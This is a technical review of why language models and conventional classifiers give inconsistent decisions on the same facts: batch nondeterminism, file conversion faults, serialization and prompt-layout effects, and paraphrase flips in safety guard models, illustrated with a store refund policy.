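Operators who run their own models can remove much of this noise, most directly by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 of its model's answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the first version of the kernels slowed a 26-second job to 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS reports that SGLang, a program for serving models, has adopted the approach.

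Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. The loss can be worse when only a few requests need repeatable answers, because every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. In one test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the total fell to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the normal fast kernels and then checks them. The check recomputes a fixed number of tokens at a time, so its order of addition never changes. If the results match, the system releases the tokens. At the first mismatch, it keeps the token from the check, discards everything after it, and continues from there. The system checks only requests marked as needing repeatable answers. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

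The prototype was also faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the tested workloads when every request needed a repeatable answer. But the speed tests used only one model, and each check briefly pauses all the other requests. The prototype also can't reuse cached prompts across requests, so a store with a long policy in its prompt would lose the savings from caching.

Caching also trades consistency for speed. In the llama.cpp tests, turning off prefix caching raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.871 seconds. Turning off only a second cache, which stores whole conversations, raised it to 0.305 seconds and cut the share of tasks that differed between repeated runs from 38.8% to 1.2%. Cached and uncached answers still differed, however. Another option is to use 32-bit numbers throughout, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

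Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead, by training it to leave wider gaps between its top two scores. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, *m* − *g*)

Here *g* is the gap and *m* is the desired margin, so the penalty is zero once the gap reaches the margin. They set *m* to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured noise because noise at that percentile could lower the leading score and raise the runner-up's score by the same amount.

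This method cut token flips by 35%, from 197 to 128, compared with ordinary training on the same maths problems. The share of answers that differed anywhere between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, though smaller margins reduced it less. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical gap as before, so an operator who needs exact repeatability would still have to check the output. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems, and the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than current leading models.

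### Repeating every request in both formats

A store that uses a commercial service usually can't choose the service's kernels or clear its caches, so it has to measure the noise by repeating every request in each format with the same model version, instructions and temperature.

A tester needs to repeat the forms as well as the messages, because the two may have different amounts of noise. Text length alone can cause this difference. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, using batches of 16, batching changed the score gap at 54.3% of positions in texts of 384 tokens and at none in texts of 512. Those lengths are specific to one model and one GPU, but a refund request often differs in length between prose and JSON. A tester who used one format's baseline for both could mistake ordinary noise in the other for a format effect.

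The timing of the repeats also matters. If the store runs all the messages on a quiet night and all the forms on a busy afternoon, differences in server load will look like differences between formats. Alternating the formats gives both similar conditions. Spreading the repeats out is better because those sent immediately after each other may reuse the same cached results and agree more often than requests from real customers would.

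Repeats are still useful on a server that is supposed to return identical outputs, because they test whether it does. If the repeat flip rate is zero, the model gives the same decision each time it reads the same text, but a trivial rewording could still change the decision in a close case. The store can check for this by also testing harmless rewordings within each format. These tests show whether switching between message and form changes decisions more often than changing a few words does.

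## How files and fields are converted before the model reads them

When a customer uploads a file, the model reads only the text, and sometimes page images, that other software has extracted from it. That software can turn two files with the same facts into very different inputs. Conventional classifiers have the same problem, although they read numbers instead of prose.

### Each file type takes its own route

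The providers' documentation shows how much a file's conversion depends on its type. The table below compares OpenAI's *File inputs*, which covers the API, with OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, Anthropic's *Files API* and Google's *Document understanding*.

| File type | OpenAI's API | ChatGPT Enterprise | Anthropic's API | Google's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXT, Markdown, JSON | Text | Text | Text | Text |
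| CSV | First 1,000 rows, plus a summary by a model | Usually Python code | Text or code, as the developer chooses | Text |
| Word | Text without images | Text without images | Developer converts it to text first | Text without charts or formatting |
| PDF | Text and page images | Text and images, if attached to a prompt | Text and images | Text and images |

A refund request in a JSON file can therefore be processed differently from the same request in a CSV file, even with one provider. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the model reads the JSON file directly. With the CSV file, it usually writes and runs a program, then reads what the program prints. By default, pandas, a common Python library for tables, cuts cells to about 50 characters when it prints them, so the model could miss the end of a long complaint. According to OpenAI, if a user asks ChatGPT Enterprise to translate a CSV file with ten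 rows of text, it tries a Python translation library, which is less accurate than the model's own translation.

### Conversion faults that raise no error

Length limits determine how much of a file the model receives. With OpenAI's API, request 1,200 in a spreadsheet is beyond the rows the software parses. ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text in the prompt and leaves the rest in a search index, from which it retrieves chunks that seem relevant. If several documents together exceed the limit, it divides the space among them, so an extra attachment can push the last pages of a refund policy out of the prompt. The model then receives an exception on those pages only if the search retrieves it. OpenAI notes that these details may change. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that a file can upload successfully and still be too large or complex for a complete analysis.

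Chunking can also separate a table's values from their labels. If the header row is in the first chunk, a later chunk may contain only `co-op survival, 9, 3, 0`, and the model has to guess which number is the playing time.

Column order matters whenever a program identifies fields by position. If a new export puts playing time before days since purchase, the program reads the customer's 9 days and 3 hours as 3 days and 9 hours. Both numbers are plausible, so a check for impossible values would not catch the swap.

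Default rules for missing values can change an answer that the customer did give. Suppose a form asks about past refunds, and a customer who has had none types "None". Pandas treats the word as a missing value unless the developer turns this rule off. If the next program fills gaps with 0, the record happens to be correct, but if it uses the average for all customers, the record is wrong.

Units and dates can change in conversion because a spreadsheet stores a value separately from its display format. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) found that widely used extractors return a cell's stored value, such as 1,000,000, even when the sheet displays it in thousands as $1,000. Excel also stores dates as day counts, so 1 December 2026 is 46357 in the file. Dates written as text can be ambiguous. If a customer buys a game on 3 April 2026, recorded as 03/04/2026, and asks for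 a refund on 10 April, the request is within the 14-day refund window, but a program that reads the purchase date as 4 March counts 37 days.

PDF files often lose structure during conversion. *Meet Your New Client* (2025) points out that a PDF describes page layout, so a converter has to reconstruct a table from drawing instructions. A PowerPoint file, by contrast, stores the table as an object.

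Converters also tend to drop colour and highlighting, which authors use to mark what matters. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, tested this on 76 policy documents whose authors had marked some requirements in red or with a highlighter. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the requirements the author had singled out, and scored the lists with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a list is both correct and complete. F1 was 0.690 with their own parser, which keeps the formatting, 0.150 with the converter docling, and 0.075 with plain text.

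No step raised an error. With docling, the model wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, about four times the rate when it had the formatting. Bold and italics made no measurable difference, probably because authors use them so often. Zhao and colleagues scanned roughly 6,460 documents and found deliberate colour or highlighting in about a third of them.

Nobody could answer this question well without seeing the colours, so the scores measure what conversion loses, not how many decisions it changes. But conversion could easily change a refund decision. If a store raises its time limit by crossing out "14" and writing "30" beside it, a plain-text version of the policy may contain both numbers without showing that "14" was crossed out.

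### The same fault in conventional classifiers

A conventional classifier bases its decisions on features, values such as hours played or refunds in the past year. Often one program computes them for training and another for live decisions. If the two programs compute a feature differently, the classifier receives values that don't mean what they meant in training, which engineers call training-serving skew. For example, if the store trains a refund classifier on playing time in hours but its live service sends minutes, the classifier treats the customer with 3 hours of playing time as if they had 180 hours.

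Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* says that a model should give exactly the same result for an example in training and in live use, and that a discrepancy probably indicates an engineering error. This metamorphic relation can be much stricter than the version for language models, because most conventional classifiers have almost no random variation between repeated runs to subtract.

Google's preferred remedy is to log the features used in live decisions and train on those. Quality improved significantly on YouTube's home page after this change. Google also advises teams to run the same code in training and in live use.

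Engineers now apply both remedies to language models. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a model that scores job candidates. One versioned configuration produces the model's input text for both training and live use. The system in *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) logs the raw features from live use and rebuilds its training prompts from them with the same templates. More than 99% of features then matched.

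Shared code does not help if the data has changed between two readings. In *USDB* (2026), engineers at ByteDance report that their recommendation models often improved in offline tests and then did worse with live users. One major cause was that some events reached the logs minutes or hours late, so the histories the engineers rebuilt for training included events that the live model had not seen. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) notes that live values can be out of date even when all the code is correct.

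The store's playing-time log could cause the same problem for a language model. The log may show 1.5 hours when the customer asks for a refund straight after playing, but 3 hours by the time an overnight job decides the same request. The policy's limit is 2 hours, so the two decisions could differ even if the model followed the policy correctly both times.

To find such differences, Felipe Almeida, writing on the blog of the bank Nubank, recommends logging the features of every live decision, regenerating the training data for the same dates and comparing the two. Google suggests tracking the share of missing values separately, because a check of the data's schema may not cover it. An operator of a language model can do much the same by storing the exact text that the model receives from each channel. When paired requests get different decisions, the operator can check the stored text to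 see whether the model received the same facts in both cases.

### A test of four commercial document systems

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of file format on complete systems, including whatever conversion the provider performs. They used the document systems of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and took 250 cases from each of four datasets:

- MedQA contains questions from US medical licensing exams.
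- Construct, which they assembled themselves, contains records with demographic and healthcare details.
- DiscrimEval comes from an Anthropic test for discrimination in decisions about people.
- Credit Card contains client records from a Taiwanese bank, and the task is to predict default.

Each case was written as TXT, Markdown, JSON and CSV, and each file was run three times on each system at temperature 0, for a total of 48,000 runs. Excel files were left out because Google's system returned parsing errors.

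The study tests three metamorphic relations. Under the first, a case must get the same decision in every format. Under the second, the answers must cite similar kinds of evidence in every format. Each answer had to list up to ten facts from the file, which a program sorted into categories such as age or symptom. A case violated the relation if the categories from two formats had a similarity below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the third, which concerns stability, a case that gets the same decision in all three runs with one format should also do so with the others.

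| Dataset | Decision differs | Evidence differs | Stability differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.42% | 16.43% | 51.94% |
| Construct | 38.17% | 20.03% | 54.80% |
| DiscrimEval | 14.97% | 35.52% | 17.10% |
| Credit Card | 61.77% | 28.60% | 57.50% |
| Average | 41.33% | 25.14% | 45.33% |

The average of 41.33% means that in about two cases in five, at least one of the four formats led to a different decision from another. For someone who has to choose a format, the flip rates between plain text and each alternative are more useful. Zhang and colleagues report them for the two datasets with authoritative answers:

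| System | MedQA: Markdown | MedQA: JSON | MedQA: CSV | Construct: Markdown | Construct: JSON | Construct: CSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.87% | 3.33% | 65.70% | 2.14% | 9.21% | 29.78% |
| Anthropic | 4.54% | 10.71% | 74.27% | 23.63% | 14.42% | 22.86% |
| Google | 2.43% | 6.72% | 14.15% | 8.20% | 13.50% | 13.92% |
| Alibaba | 6.68% | 33.24% | 20.05% | 3.60% | 1.20% | 56.00% |

CSV usually caused the most changes, and paired statistical tests confirmed that it led to more errors than TXT or Markdown. But the worst format depended on the system and the task. With JSON, Alibaba's system changed a third of its MedQA decisions and almost none of its Construct decisions. With CSV, it changed a fifth of its MedQA decisions, but its accuracy was 1.60 points higher than with plain text.

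The decision stayed the same in 36.44% of the cases where the evidence differed, or about 9% of all cases. Comparing only the decisions would miss these cases, even though the people concerned could receive different reasons depending on the file type. However, the facts the model cited may not be what determined its decision.

For one credit-card record, both the prediction and the reasons given for it changed with the file format. The record described a married 50-year-old man whose account had been inactive for five months, with one late payment in six months. Google's system predicted a default with 80% confidence when given the Markdown file, citing the late payment and the outstanding balance. It predicted no default with 95% confidence when given the JSON file, and listed his age, sex and marital status as evidence. Its explanation also mentioned that there had been only one late payment,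 so the demographic details may not have caused the reversal.

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether some formats widen the gaps between demographic groups. For each format, they measured the gap in decision rates and calculated how many standard deviations it was above the average for all formats. CSV often had the highest score, but the score can be high even when every gap is small. The highest score they report is 2.00, but with four formats the formula can't give more than √3, or about 1.73.

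### How much of the difference comes from the format

The headline rate of 41.33% counts a case if even one format disagreed, so it is not comparable with a flip rate between two formats. For OpenAI's system on MedQA, at least one format disagreed in 65.86% of cases, nearly all because of CSV. An operator who accepted only text, Markdown and JSON would have seen very few disagreements.

The rates also include repeat noise, which was large for some formats. OpenAI's system made the same decision in all three runs for only 14% of cases when given CSV files from Construct, compared with more than 95% when given plain text. When three runs don't all agree, at least two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two runs of the same CSV file disagreed at least 57% of the time (86% × 2/3). The average repeat flip rate for the two formats was therefore at least 28.7%. The flip rate between them was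 29.78%, at most about one percentage point higher.

CSV still lowered accuracy by 28.76 points compared with plain text. It made decisions erratic rather than shifting them consistently to a different answer, and the excess flip rate barely reflects that inconsistency. Testers should therefore also report each format's repeat flip rate, and its accuracy where right answers exist.

Two experts read 20 groups of files to check that all four versions had the same content, and found no differences in meaning. With a sample this small, up to about 14% of all groups could still contain such differences (at 95% confidence). Zhang and colleagues also did not isolate which stage of each system caused the changes, and leave that to future work.

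The paper gives two different figures for the largest fall in accuracy, 53.63% in the abstract and 56.00% in the main text. The models are also old, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current systems. But OpenAI's documentation still describes separate handling for CSV files, so operators have reason to test CSV files on newer models.

### Converting everything to one format

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on MedQA and Construct. Neither remedy requires retraining the model. Voting runs the same file three times and takes the majority decision. Routing first converts every file to the format that worked best for that system and task in earlier tests, such as Markdown for OpenAI's system.

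Routing reduced violations of the decision relation by 44.21 percentage points on average, and voting reduced them by 7.08. Voting can remove random variation, but if a format consistently leads to the wrong answer, all three runs usually give that answer. For Alibaba's system on MedQA, voting increased violations by 4.27 points.

However, the design of the comparison favours routing. Once routing converts all four versions to Markdown, they are essentially the same file. Routing therefore reduced violations from 50.42% to 0.14% on MedQA and from 38.17% to 0.04% on Construct. Converting everything to a poor but stable format would also have removed most of the disagreement. Voting has a similar built-in advantage on stability. It replaces three runs with one decision, so it removed every stability violation.

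Accuracy is better evidence for routing. On Construct, converting CSV files to Markdown raised the accuracy of OpenAI's system from 69.93% to 98.67%. An operator who chooses a format this way needs cases with known answers, and has to repeat the test after an update because the best format may change. The store in the refund example could convert earlier, turning messages, forms and table rows into the same record and writing every record as text in the same way. That would remove differences in layout, but the program that extracts the record could still introduce any of the conversion faults above.

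### Loan applications in different text formats

An operator who settles on one format still has to choose which, and in lending the choice can affect both accuracy and fairness. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten open models the records of loan applicants from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Nobody uploaded a file here, so the differences come from the text itself. The paper counts six serializations, although its examples show seven:

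| Serialization | How it presents an applicant |
|---|---|
| JSON | Names and values inside braces |
| List | One name and value per line |
| GReaT | "age is 32, sex is female", and so on |
| Text | A short sentence for each field |
| LIFT | One natural sentence about the whole application |
| HTML and LaTeX | A table with markup |

No language model beat logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, when the data was in JSON and the prompt had no worked examples. Most did no better than approving everyone or refusing everyone. Other serializations changed the ranking of the models. On the Ghanaian data, the best results came from Gemma-2-9b-it with GReaT and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with LIFT. On the German data, two small models trained for finance did best with List and Text. Gemma-2-27b-it did best on the American data with every serialization except LIFT. More natural wording did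 not consistently improve results.

With two to eight worked examples in the prompt, performance improved and the average differences between serializations were modest. So the choice of serialization may matter less for an operator who can supply past decisions as examples.

Azime and colleagues measured fairness between men and women in two ways. Statistical parity compares approval rates among all applicants, and equality of opportunity compares them among applicants who should be approved. The GReaT and LIFT serializations gave some of the highest accuracy scores but also widened the gaps. When the model was given eight worked examples, the gap in equality of opportunity exceeded 10 percentage points for some serializations on the Ghanaian data.

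With JSON, LLaMA-3-8B had no gap on either fairness measure in any of the three countries, but a model that refused every applicant would also have no gap. Azime and colleagues observe that the models often gave nearly all applicants the same answer, so fairness figures should be reported with approval rates.

The study does not report flip rates, meaning how many applicants got a different decision when the format changed. Some of its versions also differ in more than layout. For example, the LIFT versions corrected misspelled column names such as "xperience", which could have helped the models for reasons unrelated to sentence form. The study tested only open models from 2024 or earlier. Its results on the German data also differed noticeably across three wordings of the instructions.

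Medical records also give mixed results. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) asked small language models to identify early kidney disease in 284 people from Bangladesh, with each record written as a list or as sentences. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for people with and without the disease, so guessing scores 0.5. With the same instructions and no worked examples, Qwen-3-8B scored 0.78 with lists and 0.62 with sentences, while Mistral-7B scored 0.77 and 0.79 respectively. When the instructions came in a conversational format, Mistral's score with lists fell to 0.50.

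The paper also includes an example of a serialization that changes the facts. Its sample list contains "History of diabetes: No", but the matching sample text reads "The patient has diabetes." This may be a mistake in the paper's explanation rather than in the experiment. In a live system, the same mistake would give the model a false medical history, and a round-trip check would catch it.

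## How models and safety classifiers react to wording and layout

A model can make different decisions about the same request when it arrives as a message, a set of labelled fields or a table row, even if the facts are identical, because wording and layout are also part of the input. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is, and much of their evidence is indirect. Many studies report average accuracy on exam questions instead of individual decisions, and many vary the operator's instructions but not the request.

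### Three proposed causes

A change of wording or layout may change a model's decision because it gives the model different tokens. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found one way this might happen. They studied prompts that contain worked examples, such as past refund requests with their decisions, and changed only the character that separates the examples. In a task where the model had to look up an answer in the examples, they measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it computes the next one. With separators that led to better answers, the model gave more weight to the tokens it needed.

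Sclar and colleagues found a related pattern using FormatSpread. Accuracy tended to vary more between formats on tasks where the format was easier to identify from the model's internal representations. Neither finding proves that these internal differences caused the changes in accuracy.

Another explanation is that models do better with formats that were common in their training data. This is hard to check because most companies don't publish that data, and the results only partly fit. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) compared four prompt formats in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* and found that GPT-3.5 did best with JSON on a general knowledge exam, while a GPT-4 model did best with Markdown and worst with JSON. In the tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-4o did best with "@" between examples, although "@" is an uncommon separator. Later experiments show that further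 training on varied wordings can make a model less sensitive to them, but this doesn't show that unfamiliar formats caused the sensitivity.

The last explanation is that a model may read structured text as data to process rather than as an instruction to follow. It comes from *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), which describes a filter for prompts that programmers send to coding assistants. The filter is a language model whose system prompt contains a policy on passwords, personal data and other sensitive content. Park, Kim and Shim wrote the policy once as prose and once as JSON, then tested both versions with the same model on the same 927 prompts.

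| Policy written as | Accuracy | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 96.8% | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| JSON | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1.3% |

With the JSON policy, accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower, but there were fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues did not test whether the model treated the JSON as data. They suggest that a phrase like "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical" conveys more of the intent than a JSON rule can. If so, the two versions of the policy differed slightly in content.

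The figures for JSON also conflict. The test set had 368 sensitive prompts and 559 harmless ones, so the last two columns imply about 27 missed prompts and 7 false alarms. Those 34 errors would put accuracy at about 96.3%, almost the same as with prose. The paper's significance test fits the lower figure of 90.7%, so the size of the gap between JSON and prose is uncertain.

Even if the gap is real, it concerns the format of the operator's policy. A customer's refund request is data whatever its format, and a store wants the model to treat it as data.

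### The first measurements

FormatSpread drew attention to the problem in 2023. Testing every format on every question would cost too much, so the tool searches for the best and worst formats within a budget:

1. It samples a set of equivalent formats and keeps a running estimate of each one's accuracy, including how uncertain that estimate is.
2. It draws a random plausible accuracy for each format from these estimates.
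3. It tests the format with the highest draw on a few new questions and updates the estimate.
4. After spending half the budget this way, it looks for the worst format by picking the lowest draws instead.

With 10 formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of worked examples. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a test with 320 formats. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove these differences.

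The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other model led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14% of the time.

These results all measure accuracy. A spread also compares only the most and least accurate formats, so it tends to grow as testers try more formats. It does not show how much accuracy would typically change if a store switched from one format to another.

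A 2024 study by He et al. tested four OpenAI models with larger changes, writing whole prompts, including instructions and examples, as plain text, Markdown, YAML (another notation for labelled data) or JSON. On the general knowledge exam, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. An early GPT-4 model solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems with plain text but only 21.95% with JSON. A newer GPT-4 model varied much less on the same problems, solving between 82.9% and 86.6%.

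On the exam, only 16% of GPT-3.5's individual responses were identical between Markdown and JSON, while GPT-4 models gave identical responses more than half the time. The 16% is surprisingly low because, even if the answers in the two formats had been unrelated, both would have been correct on about 30% of questions (the product of the two accuracies, 0.500 × 0.597). The comparison therefore probably counted some differences in how the model expressed its answer, as well as in which option it chose.

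### How much comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of problem. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, labels for the answer options and instructions for responding.

For multiple-choice questions, a common scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and counts the highest as its choice, rather than using the answer the model writes. For open questions, a program may look for an answer in a fixed form. Either method can mark a model wrong when a template changes only how it phrases a correct answer.

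Hua and colleagues scored the models with these methods and then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each full response matched the correct answer. On a science exam, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The average correlation between templates in the ranking of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the improvement doesn't depend on using a language model to score.

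This is strong evidence that the scoring inflated many of the early accuracy results. FormatSpread's main results used the same kind of probability comparison. But results for individual questions were less stable. In the paper's own check, human annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of questions were right under every template or wrong under every template. The share was 86% on the science exam but 52% on a much harder one. Correctness varied across the 12 templates for the other 27% of questions, but it would differ less often between any two templates, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

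The scoring problem also matters outside research, because a store's program has to extract a decision from each answer. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured both problems separately. They had eight small open models sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and return the category in JSON, using four wordings of the instructions and running each three times.

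Qwen2.5-7B chose a different category in 4.6% to 5.9% of cases when the instructions were paraphrased. When the original instructions were run three times, 2.3% of articles got a different category in at least one run, so rewording added roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Rewording affected the output format far more, with the model producing usable JSON 98.6% of the time with the original instructions and 31.2% with one paraphrase. A program that read only valid JSON would have lost most of the decisions made with that paraphrase, although the model had usually chosen the same category.

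### Effects that remain

Su and colleagues found that changing just the one character that separates worked examples in a prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. They tried 30 separators, and the gap between the best and worst on the general knowledge exam was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger model was no more robust on a test of common sense, where the gap was 29.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 for the 70B version.

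GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge exam ranged from 78.59% with "@" as the separator to 32.97% with "?". Most separators gave results much closer together than this. The average was 69.30% and the standard deviation was 8.80 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Some of the lost accuracy may come from correct answers that the scoring didn't recognise.

An easy fix is to name the separator in the prompt, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.2 points. A store that includes past decisions in its prompt could also name its separator, or use a line break, which was one of the best separators in these tests.

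Newer models with detailed instructions seem much less sensitive to layout. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) had GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.5 and a smaller version of each classify 2,838 texts from economics experiments, for example by whether a player was making a promise. They gave the models the same instructions in five layouts, from Markdown with headings to plain unformatted text. They then compared each of the other four layouts with Markdown on three tasks and four models, for a total of 48 comparisons.

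When the prompt gave one-line definitions of the categories, changing the layout significantly affected accuracy in 12 of the 48 comparisons, half of them for the smallest model. When it gave the full instructions that human annotators had used, layout had a significant effect in only 2. The few effects had no consistent direction. Translating the full instructions into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one percentage point when the prompt had no worked examples.

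The detail in the instructions mattered far more than its presentation. On one task about strategic reasoning, GPT 5.4's accuracy rose from 47.4% with the short definitions to 81.3% with the full instructions. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest rewording instructions as a test, since a change in the results probably means the instructions are too vague. In the refund model's case, the policy might never explain what counts as a good reason to make an exception to the two-hour limit.

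This study is encouraging for operators, but it can't show that individual decisions were stable. Its statistical test only compares how often decisions are correct under each layout, so it misses changes in individual decisions that cancel out. The researchers also kept only texts that both human annotators had classified the same way, which removes many of the borderline cases where decisions are most likely to change. They varied the layout of the instructions but not of the texts being classified.

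### Questions without a fixed answer

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared factual questions with questions about political views and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. The models were less consistent on the questions about views and values. Close cases under a refund policy that leaves exceptions to the store's judgement are similar in that they have no set correct answer.

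For each question and each type of change, this study measures consistency as the share of prompt versions that got the most common answer. A score of 1 means every version got the same answer.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
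| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Separators, spacing, capitals and field layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Layout had a larger effect than synonyms or paraphrases, especially on belief questions. The consistency scores understate how often two versions of a prompt get different answers. If nine of ten versions get the same answer, consistency is 0.9, but two versions picked at random get different answers 20% of the time. Kamal and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the inconsistency may be random variation between runs.

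The scores for option order need more caution. The paper explains how it matched answers after changing the labels, but for a changed order it mentions only keeping track of the correct answer, which belief questions don't have. If it compared letters rather than the options they stood for, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent.

A refund decision differs from a political opinion because the policy limits what the model can reasonably decide. But the results suggest that tests on factual questions may underestimate how often wording changes a discretionary decision.

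Finding one good wording does not solve the problem either, because a wording that helps with one request may hurt with the next. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) examined why a model's results on individual examples vary. On average, 54% of the variability came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example.

### Flips in safety classifiers

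Many services use a guard model, a classifier that checks whether a language model's response is safe before the user sees it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested how harmless rewording affects six open guard models. Each model scores a response's safety from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as safe. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so the classifier labelled the second refusal unsafe.

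Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to paraphrase a set of responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase got a different label from the original. They reported the results in three bands, according to the original's score:

| Guard model | Safe band (0.75 to 1) | Ambiguous band (0.25 to 0.75) | Unsafe band (0 to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
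| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

These are decisions about individual responses, not flip rates between two versions. A response with more paraphrases has more chances to count as a flip.

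The bands also differ greatly in size. The paper gives their score ranges but not the number of responses in each. For the larger Granite model, the safe band must contain at least 1,500 responses to produce a rate of 0.06%, while the 60.00% rate in the unsafe band could come from as few as 3 out of 5. The high rates in the unsafe bands may therefore rest on very few cases. If most responses score as safe, some flips in the unsafe bands are also to be expected, because an unusually low score is more likely to be an error that a paraphrase corrects.

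Some paraphrases probably changed the meaning. The small model that wrote them also filtered them, and on a separate benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at the main setting met the paper's standard for similar meaning. One published pair replaces "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. The larger LLaMA Guard model scored the first sentence 0.21 and the second 0.90, and the change in meaning may partly justify that difference.

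### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The method needs no human labels. For each set of *n* paraphrases with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it chooses a target *t* and adjusts the model to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

Using the mean score as the target produced few flips, but it also raised scores, so the classifiers became more consistent partly by calling more responses safe. Accuracy fell on a benchmark with human safety labels.

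The preferred method sets the target according to how the scores are distributed. If most are low and a few are much higher, it sets the target near the 25th percentile, so that the few high scores can't make the whole set look safe. If most are high and a few are much lower, it uses the 75th percentile. If the scores are spread roughly evenly, it uses the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

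This method lowered the average flip rate across the three bands and six models from 36.08% to 14.90%. Accuracy on the benchmark improved for five of the six models, usually by one to three percentage points.

The average may overstate the improvement because it weights each band equally, although the safe band is probably much larger than the others. When Pinneri and Louizos instead split the responses at the decision threshold, the flip rate among responses scored unsafe fell for all six models, but the rate among those scored safe rose for five. For the larger LLaMA Guard model, the rate fell from 59.09% to 50.00% among responses scored unsafe and rose from 0.54% to 1.59% among those scored safe. The total number of flips may therefore have fallen much less than the average suggests, or even risen.

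The flip rate within a score band can also improve when no decision has changed. The paper tests temperature scaling, which makes a classifier's scores less extreme without retraining it. This temperature is separate from the one that controls sampling. The flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous band fell from about 50% to 3%. But scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so every label stayed the same and responses only moved from one band to another. An operator who reports flips by score band should therefore also report the total.

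Sadrieh tackled the same problem in general-purpose language models by training on several wordings of each instruction. Each wording produces its own adjustment to each of the model's parameters, and for 57% of parameters, at least two of these adjustments went in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, which cancels about a fifth of their total size.

Sadrieh's methods compare the adjustments that different wordings produce for each parameter and average only those in the most common direction. When training updated the whole model, this nearly halved the variation on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Adding more wordings to ordinary training raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variation, so an operator can't take higher accuracy as a sign that decisions have become more consistent.

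### Harmless requests that models refuse

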